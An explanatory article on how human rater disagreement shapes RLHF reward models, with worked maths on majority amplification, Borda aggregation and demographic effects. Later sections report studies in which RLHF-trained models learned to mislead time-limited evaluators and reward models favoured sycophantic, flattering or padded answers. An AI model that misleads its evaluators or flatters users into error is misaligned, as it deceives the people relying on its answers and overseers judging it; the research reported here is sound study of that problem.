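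InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with one another more than the screened ones did. The two groups may have judged different answers, so we can't conclude that screening lowers agreement. But there is no sign that raters chosen for agreeing with the researchers agreed more with one another.

Anthropic's agreement figure is probably low in large part because its workers could define "helpful" for themselves. The company had selected them for the quality of their conversations, not for agreement. At one stage about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, so their own definitions of the word had a large influence on it.

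Agreement can still be low in newer studies. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, had 468 Prolific workers score 900 answers. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.320 on an alpha coefficient, where 1 is perfect.

#### How accurate can a reward model be?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a test of whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned the tastes of particular raters. The researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters in their training data. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new raters, although all five groups came from the same small pool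 of contractors.

It's hard to tell whether 72.4% is a good score, because a 73% agreement rate can arise in different ways. Suppose every pair contains one answer that is really better, and each rater picks it 84% of the time. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73% of cases. A perfect reward model would predict 84% of individual choices, so 72.4% would leave plenty of room for improvement.

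Suppose instead that all raters agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They again agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but now even a perfect reward model could predict only 73% of their choices, so InstructGPT's would be almost as good as possible. Raters would also agree 73% of the time if 84% of them had one taste and 16% had the opposite taste. A developer therefore needs more than the agreement rate to work out why raters disagree.

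### Why do raters disagree?

#### Mistakes

Extra raters help most when disagreement comes from independent mistakes. If each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, a majority vote of three picks it about 93% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that even without extra raters, a reward model with enough data ranks answers correctly on average if the noise affects every answer in the same way. Shared mistakes, such as never checking links, don't cancel out, and they can make the agreement rate misleadingly high.

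#### Unclear tasks

*Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowd workers comparing two answers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave a single overall preference. They agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.23 on overall preference, 0.38 on helpfulness and 0.33 on safety.

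With the single question, each worker had to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, so two workers who saw the same strengths and faults could still choose differently. With separate questions, that trade-off still has to be made, but the developer can make it openly.

Raters can disagree because they interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The three psychiatrists similarly had different ideas of what a chatbot's "boundaries" required. Each rater may answer consistently, so asking the same person twice won't reveal the problem. Developers have to ask raters how they understood the word and then rewrite the instructions.

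#### Real differences of value

Some disagreements would remain even if every rater were careful and the question were clear. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied feedback in Malaysia, where they expected culture, religion and region to affect what counts as a good answer. They cite a 2024 youth survey in which 49% supported privileges for ethnic groups classed as Bumiputera (mainly Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

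Chua and colleagues recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and used prompts based on local online discussions. Three participants judged each prompt's three answers, marking each one acceptable or not. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three participants. A developer that kept only the most popular answer to each of these prompts would discard others that most participants had also accepted.

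Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved answers, so the number of such prompts can't show that different values produced the pattern. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some defended the discarded answers on coherent practical or cultural grounds.

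For example, if the question is when Malaysia became independent, one rater might accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another might accept 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Neither is mistaken, and adding more raters would only show the developer which date is more popular.

#### Answers without a settled preference

People also answer questions when they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers were almost unrelated to those they had given months earlier. Many apparently had no stable view. A rater who must choose between two answers on an unfamiliar moral question may also choose without one.

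Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this problem in two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so we shouldn't attribute the whole 18.6% to missing preferences. But they found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, and collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't correct that.

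A rater who answers inconsistently, picking answer A in 75% of situations, may still have a weak but real preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to train on it. They would exclude or give less weight to ratings that have no plausible basis, such as wildly different scores for a routine greeting. They recommend improving the question when raters form a judgement on the spot, because small changes in wording can change the choice. For example, people react differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

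### How a 58% majority becomes a 96% habit

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. Answer A is a blunt critique and answer B is gentle encouragement. Among the raters, 60% like bluntness and choose A nine times in ten. The other 40% prefer encouragement and choose A only one time in ten. Pooling all their choices gives A a share of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58

The reward model learns scores r_A and r_B that reproduce this share. By the usual formula for comparisons, σ(r_A − r_B) must equal 0.58, so

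r_A − r_B = ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

where ln is the natural logarithm. The reward model would learn exactly the same gap if every rater slightly preferred A and chose it 58% of the time. Nothing in the scores shows that the raters form two groups with strong, opposite tastes.

Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to earn a high score without moving too far from its starting point. Suppose it begins by giving A and B equally often, and let p be its new probability of giving A. If these are the only two possible answers, training tries to maximise

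p · r_A + (1 − p) · r_B − β [ p · ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / 0.5) ]

The first two terms are the average score. The part in square brackets measures how far the model has moved from equal odds, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving. When p rises a little, the average score grows in proportion to r_A − r_B, while the penalty grows in proportion to β · ln(p / (1 − p)). The best p is where the two balance:

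ln(p / (1 − p)) = (r_A − r_B) / β

With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.32 / 0.1 = 3.2, so the odds of A are e^3.2, or about 25 to 1, and p is about 96%. The model gives encouragement only about 4% of the time, although raters chose it 42% of the time.

| Penalty weight β | How often the best model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' 58% exactly. With β = 0.02, which is in the range that worked best for InstructGPT, the odds of A would exceed ten million to one. Real training usually stops long before this optimum, and a real chat model can write many answers besides A and B, but the example still shows which way training pushes the model and how strongly.

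Raising β isn't a good remedy. A penalty strong enough to preserve minority tastes would also preserve many mistakes, because it limits what the model learns from clear majorities too. If 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, a model trained with β = 1 and equal starting odds would still give the wrong answer 5% of the time.

### Pooled comparisons work like an election

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers the raters compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or mood, or the instructions for that batch of comparisons. They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. Apart from a constant, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate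 against each of the others.

The proof uses the fact that when the loss is as small as possible, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer matches that answer's average win rate in the data. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, so the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

Suppose the writer's chatbot can also give a balanced answer, with both praise and criticism. For simplicity, assume each rater now follows a fixed ranking. From best to worst, the 60% who like bluntness rank the answers blunt, balanced, gentle. The other 40% rank them balanced, gentle, blunt.

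| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against balanced | Wins against gentle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Gentle | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt answer beats each of the others in a direct vote, but the balanced answer has the higher average and gets the highest score. Fitting the usual formula gives scores of about 1.55 for balanced, 1.24 for blunt and 0 for gentle. The reward model would predict that 58% of raters prefer balanced to blunt, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that would win every head-to-head vote.

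Many people would be happy with this outcome, because the balanced answer is nobody's last choice. But it wins only when the gentle answer is also an option, even though hardly anyone likes the gentle answer best. If raters compared only the blunt and balanced answers, the blunt one would win. A developer can therefore change which answer wins by changing which alternatives the model produces, even if raters' preferences stay the same.

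Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like bluntness falsely rank the balanced answer last, its average falls to 40% and the blunt answer wins. A paid rater has little reason to do this, but someone who wants to change how a public chatbot talks about politics might do it.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers, and the model changes as developers collect more data. The Borda count is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect in a commercial model, but it doesn't predict the result exactly.

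#### Comparisons don't record how much people care

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the poorer ones.

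Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of customers who need it and is one point worse for each of the other 80%. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so mentioning it is better on average, but 80% of customers will prefer the answer that leaves it out. A comparison records only which answer someone prefers, so a life-changing benefit counts the same as a mild annoyance. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify which answer has the higher average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons.

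Asking raters how strongly they feel could help. Anthropic's 2022 interface recorded this, but the company dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Weighting comparisons by strength would give more influence to raters who exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

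### Meta's experiment with three raters

Paying several people to judge each pair is expensive, so developers need to know where it helps most. Nie and colleagues had three raters choose the more engaging answer in each pair from Meta's AI characters. They then trained reward models on three versions of the labels. One version kept only the pairs on which all three raters agreed, another kept all three labels even when they conflicted, and the third used one randomly chosen label per pair.

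They also made two tests, one with a single random label for every pair and the other with only unanimous pairs. The table shows how often the reward models picked the answer that the test labels favoured. "Separate" means the model scored each answer on its own, as reward models usually do, and "together" means it was given both answers and picked one.

| Training labels | Single-label test, separate | Unanimous test, separate | Single-label test, together | Unanimous test, together |
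|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this data | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

After training, the models that scored answers separately did about four points better on the unanimous test, but only 0 to 1.2 points better on the single-label test. A team that used only single labels might have concluded that the training had failed.

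Nie and colleagues blame noise in the single labels, which is probably most of the explanation. When two raters prefer A and one prefers B, one rater's label, picked at random, will be B a third of the time, so even a model that always sides with the majority will be marked wrong on about a third of these pairs. But noise may not explain everything. Even raters choosing at random would be unanimous on a quarter of the pairs, so a four-point gain on the unanimous pairs should raise the overall score by at least a point, unless the models got worse on the contested ones. Two of the three models that scored answers separately showed no such rise, though that could be chance unless the test sets were very large.

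The kind of training label made little difference. Models trained on one random label per pair did about as well on the unanimous test as those trained only on unanimous pairs. For a subjective quality such as engagement, a developer with a fixed budget might therefore do best to have one person label each training pair and several people label each pair in a smaller test set. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. When they taught the characters to decide when to create a picture, they kept only examples on which several reviewers agreed.

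A model could score well on a test that includes only pairs on which all the raters agreed, and still favour one group's taste on all the contested questions.

### Ways to combine conflicting labels

A majority label records only the winner of a vote among several raters. This works well when the minority made independent mistakes, but it exaggerates small differences when people really disagree. In the blunt critique example, where the pooled share was 58%, a majority of three randomly chosen raters would favour A about 62% of the time. The gap between the scores would grow from 0.32 to 0.49, and with β = 0.1 the model would give A 99% of the time. Discarding pairs with close votes doesn't help the minority either, because it removes the evidence that anyone disagreed.

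A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. For the same example, the training loss is

loss = −[ 0.58 · log σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.42 · log σ(r_B − r_A) ]

If 58% of raters prefer A and the reward model trains on a soft label of 0.58, its loss is smallest when it predicts 58% for A, so it doesn't exaggerate the majority. Training on all the conflicting labels, as Nie and colleagues did in one version of their experiment, has the same effect on average. But each answer gets a single score, so reinforcement learning still turns the 58% into 96%. A soft label of 0.58 also looks the same whether raters hold strong opposing views, share a weak preference or have no opinion.

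#### Distributions instead of single scores

A reward model can instead estimate a range of scores for each answer. In one version of the method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives every answer an average score μ and a spread s. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In another version, the model gives a probability to each of several possible scores.

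The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, half of them about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't include which question the raters had answered, so the question was hidden context. In the version with an average and a spread, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness. With the two mixed, this fell to 53%, so the method had detected the conflict without labels marking it.

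They then tested whether this information could prevent jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. For each jailbreak prompt, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one. The table shows how often the harmful answer scored higher, and how often the model's scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The last two rows use the version with several possible scores.

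| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, normal use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Cautious use" means judging an answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution, so an answer that some labels strongly favour and others condemn gets a low score. The improvement came from this rule, since without it the distribution-based model picked harmful answers more often than the single-score model did. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them, so we can't tell how much safer a finished chatbot would have been.

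A cautious rule works better for dangerous requests than for matters of taste. If the same rule were applied to comments on a short story, it could reject both the blunt and the gentle answer because each has strong opponents, and favour a bland one that nobody minds. A distribution of ratings shows that raters disagree, but the developer still has to decide whose objections should count.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates the probability of each rating on a fixed scale. Its distribution can have two peaks, one for raters who like an answer and one for those who don't. The paper reports 2.9% to 7.4% higher accuracy than earlier reward models on standard tests. But those tests measure how often a model picks the preferred answer, so they don't show whether the peaks correspond to real groups of people.

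#### Separate rewards

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group of raters. In the example with the blunt critique, one model would score A higher than B by 2.2, and the other would do the reverse. The chatbot can serve both groups well if it has information about which kind of comments a user likes.

If one chatbot has to treat everyone alike, using a separate reward model for each group may not protect the minority. Averaging the two gaps by group size gives 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.44, which favours A even more than the original 0.32. The developer could give the smaller group more weight, but can't determine how much from the data, because a point on one group's reward model isn't comparable with a point on the other's.

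Separate rewards also leave less training data for each group, and they require the developer to know which group each rater and user belongs to, which may mean collecting sensitive information. Preferences also vary within groups, and Chua and colleagues reject the idea that each Malaysian ethnic group has a fixed set of preferences. Personalising the reward for every individual avoids that assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether each person's preferences are stable enough to learn. A model that learns what each user likes to hear could also become more sycophantic.

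Sometimes the best answer isn't among those the raters compared. Suppose they see two answers about Malaysia's origins, one giving only 1957 and the other only 1963. A better answer would say that Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. No way of counting the raters' votes can produce that answer, but a rater who is free to write a new one can supply it.

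## Whose tastes and errors does the model learn?

A developer can combine raters' labels as fairly as possible and still train a biased model, because the raters may not represent the users or may all make the same mistake. Varying the pool of raters can correct a bias in taste, but not an error that everyone shares. For example, if most raters are students, the model may learn a student's sense of humour, and hiring older people would help. But if nearly everyone trusts a confident answer more than a hesitant one, the older raters will probably trust it too.

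A difference in ratings also doesn't prove a difference in the trained model. Two groups may rate answers differently, but if one is much smaller, its ratings may hardly affect training. Most studies of raters' backgrounds compare only the ratings.

### Do raters' backgrounds affect their ratings?

Most projects have three to five people judge each item, which is too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The team aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age ranges and four ethnic categories. It then removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgements of every conversation.

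With so many judgements, researchers can work out how much a small panel's verdict depends on who is on it. If 60% of the raters call a conversation unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it safe about 35% of the time. With five raters the figure is about 32%, so adding two raters doesn't help much.

Members of the same group also disagree with each other. Latino raters agreed with one another most on one of Aroyo's measures, and White raters did on two others. A developer therefore can't rely on one rater to represent a whole group.

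Recruiting a varied pool of raters doesn't guarantee that a varied group will judge each prompt. Chua and colleagues recruited from Malaysia's main ethnic groups but assigned people to prompts at random, so all three judges of a prompt could have had the same background. Aroyo and colleagues avoided this by having every rater judge every item, which would be too expensive for most training data.

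#### Offensive comments and reading tests

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. One group of 262 rated how offensive Reddit comments were, from 1 to 5. On average, Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people under 25 did. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

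White raters' average scores also matched the comments' original labels more closely (a correlation of 0.66) than Black or Asian raters' did (about 0.4). Pei and Jurgens infer that White people probably wrote the original labels. But each comment had about nine raters, most of them White, so White raters' averages combined more ratings and were less noisy. They would match the labels better even if all groups had the same opinions.

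Another 459 people answered questions about a passage by highlighting the relevant words. This task has a right answer, but accuracy still varied with background. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had stopped at high school, and people in their early fifties scored about 0.12 higher than those under 25. Accuracy also differed by race, which Pei and Jurgens link to unequal schooling, although they couldn't test the cause with their survey.

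These gaps require a different response from those in the offensiveness ratings. A developer may want to preserve raters' different opinions about an insult, but not their mistakes about what a passage says. But it shouldn't assume its answer key is always right. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 imperfect answers and found 8 cases where the raters were right and the official key was wrong.

#### One model for everyone

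*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 chatbot models in late 2023. Participants chose the subjects, including some that were controversial in their communities, and rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden from them. The sample included groups of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, roughly matched to each country's census, but it was disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone used English. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, still uses this data because few other collections link people's choices to detailed profiles of them.

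The models' ranking changed with who rated them. PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than in the overall ranking, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

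Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups from the US sample, had each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how well that model suited other people. Groups of 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100 did.

Groups of 100 White people seemed to choose a better model for the sample as a whole than representative groups did, but a worse one for people who weren't White. Most of the sample was White, so its average mainly reflected White participants' ratings. A developer that checks only average satisfaction could conclude that an all-White pool was an improvement.

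The most popular model was people's first choice 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others. Chance would give about 25% with four models, so it was a clear favourite, but people still preferred another model more than half the time. Kirk and colleagues compared existing models rather than training new ones, so their results show only how the choice of raters can affect which model a developer selects.

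### What happens when the pool changes?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five answers to prompts about gender. An old model without safety training wrote the answers. For some of them, the researchers told the model to write as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person, so the raters saw a wide range of material.

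People rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings). Raters of the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time. About a fifth of the answers rated emotionally aware were also rated toxic.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but this figure refers to odds. If a woman had a 30% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man with otherwise similar characteristics would have a 26% chance. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher among conservatives than liberals, and 44% higher among Black raters than White raters. (The paper's summary gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the result for a different quality, sensitivity.)

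The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups they were comparing. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers.

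| Groups compared | Difference in ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men were less likely to call answers toxic | Men's ratings produced more toxic answers, by 0.035 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives were more likely to see emotional awareness | Conservatives' ratings produced less emotional awareness, by 0.049 |
| Black and White raters | Black raters were more likely to see emotional awareness | Black raters' ratings produced less emotional awareness, by 0.046 |

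Both scores run from 0 to 1. Each answer either showed emotional awareness or didn't, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. These effects are small but statistically significant, and they were consistent across the seven models. Changing the group that rated either toxicity or emotional awareness had no detectable effect on the other score.

Models trained on ratings from the groups that saw more emotional awareness in answers showed less of it themselves. One possible explanation is that generous ratings distinguish less between answers. If a rater calls both a mediocre answer and an excellent one emotionally aware, those ratings don't train the model to favor the excellent one. Men's greater tolerance of toxicity would fit the same pattern, but Ali and colleagues did not test this explanation.

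The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to that of White liberals. If so, the model trained on Black raters' choices might suit Black users better than its score suggests. The scores show that the choice of raters changed the models, but to learn which model served each group better, researchers would have to ask people from each group which one they preferred.

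Nor did each group have a single taste, since agreement about toxicity within the six groups was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha.

#### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tried five ways of handling conflicting toxicity ratings, with about three raters per answer. The table shows how much training reduced the models' toxicity scores.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
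|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

In this experiment, how the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whether men or women had supplied them. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. The gap between those two methods was 0.084, more than twice the gap between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

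Some of the gap may come from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but a majority vote leaves at most one for each of the 1,761 answers. Only about 260 answers had unanimous ratings, which could explain why using only those answers worked so badly. The paper doesn't report a comparison with equal amounts of data.

The amount of data probably isn't the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average preserves some information about how strongly people felt. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, the most common rating is 1, but the average is about 2.3, which rounds to 2. Using a two-point scale instead of a five-point one also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198, but the researchers dropped neutral ratings to make that scale, so they lost data there as well.

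In Meta's experiment with its AI characters, by contrast, the kind of training label made little difference. That experiment was about engagement and trained only reward models, so the two results don't directly conflict. Still, they are a reason not to use one method for every task.

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer and more inclusive. Their evidence supports the claim about safety better than the one about inclusiveness, because they measured average toxicity, which can fall without the model becoming any better for a minority.

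Findings about particular groups of raters may not hold for other material. Ali and colleagues found that toxicity ratings differed between men and women but not between Black and White raters. For offensive comments, Pei and Jurgens found a difference between Black and White raters but not between men and women. Adjusting every man's rating by a fixed amount might therefore correct one dataset but distort another.

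### Raters can't choose an answer they never see

Recruiting a varied pool of raters does little good if the answers they compare all express the same values. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer an answer that draws on her faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers two secular answers, raters in the first group can only choose between them, and the developer never learns that they wanted a religious one.

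*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Meta, measured how often this might happen. It surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations. Three answers were designed to express different values, and the fourth was the usual answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

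The researchers focused on two well-known differences in values. One is between traditional or religious values and secular ones, and the other is between "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. People's choices varied widely within every country. But in English, all 21 language models the team tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

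Drawing several answers from the same model didn't help much. On average, only 15% of sets of four included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably increase the variety of values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the request didn't name either kind of value.

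To test how this affected training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge choose the answers that best fitted a particular value. With ordinary sets of answers, fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance. With the more varied sets, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the finished models, so the test shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that people would like the resulting models.

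Meta then used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and raters earned $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ about the same answers. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice, which can reveal that they wanted an answer that wasn't available.

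The range of answers shown to raters limits how much changing the raters can change what the model learns. InstructGPT's contractors were young and well educated, but if every answer they saw had the same outlook, replacing them with a perfectly representative sample of the world's population would have taught the model little about other outlooks.

### Errors that most raters share

A short formula shows how little extra raters help against a shared error. Suppose each rater's score for an answer is the score it deserves, plus a shared error b and a random personal error with a typical size of s. If n raters make their personal errors independently, the average squared error of their combined score is

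b² + s²/n

With b = 0.5 and s = 1, this is 1.25 for one rater, 0.50 for four and 0.26 for a hundred. Adding more raters can never bring it below 0.25, because the shared error remains.

A mixed pool helps if groups make opposite errors. With two groups, the pool's shared error is

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the groups' errors and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of the pool, which add up to 1. If one group overrates blunt answers by 0.5 and the other underrates them by 0.5, an equal mixture has no error. But if they overrate confident answers by 0.4 and 0.6, every mixture overrates them by at least 0.4.

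#### Length and confidence

Raters often have to rely on what they can see easily, such as an answer's length and layout. Kirk and colleagues found that people in PRISM gave higher scores to longer answers, even though the models were instructed to write no more than 50 words. Numbered lists and a question at the end also raised scores, while refusals lowered them. A longer answer may be more useful, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. These and other stylistic features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, but a model can exploit a small advantage repeatedly during training.

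In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers missed more factual errors when answers sounded assertive. The researchers had language models write more or less assertive answers, asked crowd workers to mark the errors, and compared the results with more careful expert checks. The workers' overall quality ratings also gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

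Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a confident wrong one. Raters who check the facts choose the correct answer 80% of the time, and those who don't choose it 40% of the time. The wrong answer will get most of the votes if fewer than a quarter of the raters check. Recruiting from more countries won't change the result if the new raters check just as rarely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found that training on human approval made a model more convincing but no better at answering questions about long texts or solving programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to judge the model's answers. After training, they accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the texts and 18.3 for the programs.

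The researchers hadn't told the model to deceive anyone. A wrong answer with a convincing argument can earn the same approval as a correct answer, so training can strengthen both kinds of answer. The time limits made errors harder to find, and the models are now outdated, so we can't infer from the figures how often current chatbots mislead people. But contractors on commercial projects also work under time limits.

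#### Agreement with the user

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed about 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer. It raised an answer's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points when the other measured features were equal.

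"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The reward model scored an answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a brief truthful one 95% of the time. More detailed corrections did better, so the result partly reflects how little the brief answers explained. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the sycophantic answer still scored higher than a detailed correction almost half the time.

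Newer work suggests that training can exaggerate raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one had been altered to make it longer, vaguer or more flattering, or to add lists or jargon. The reward models scored the altered answer higher more than 60% of the time, and their choices often differed from people's. So even if raters only slightly prefer long answers, a reward model may treat length as a reliable sign of quality.

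*Don't Blame The Preferences* found that raters' choices aren't the only source of sycophancy, so a developer whose model is too agreeable needs to test it at each stage of training before blaming the raters.

### Can the public help write the rules?

Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow, instead of asking them to rate its answers. This gives the public a say in decisions that employees usually make, and people can propose a rule even if no existing answer follows it.

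In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. They cast more than 38,000 votes on proposed rules and contributed 1,127 of their own. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with the set its staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

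Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic didn't replace its own constitution with the public's after this experiment, but it later added a principle on disability rights from the project to the rules for Claude 3.

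Anthropic's staff also made many of the decisions between the vote and the finished model. They removed some statements, combined similar ones and rewrote the rest for training. A statement such as "the AI should be fair" can lead to quite different behaviour depending on its final wording, so the public vote doesn't fully determine how the model behaves.

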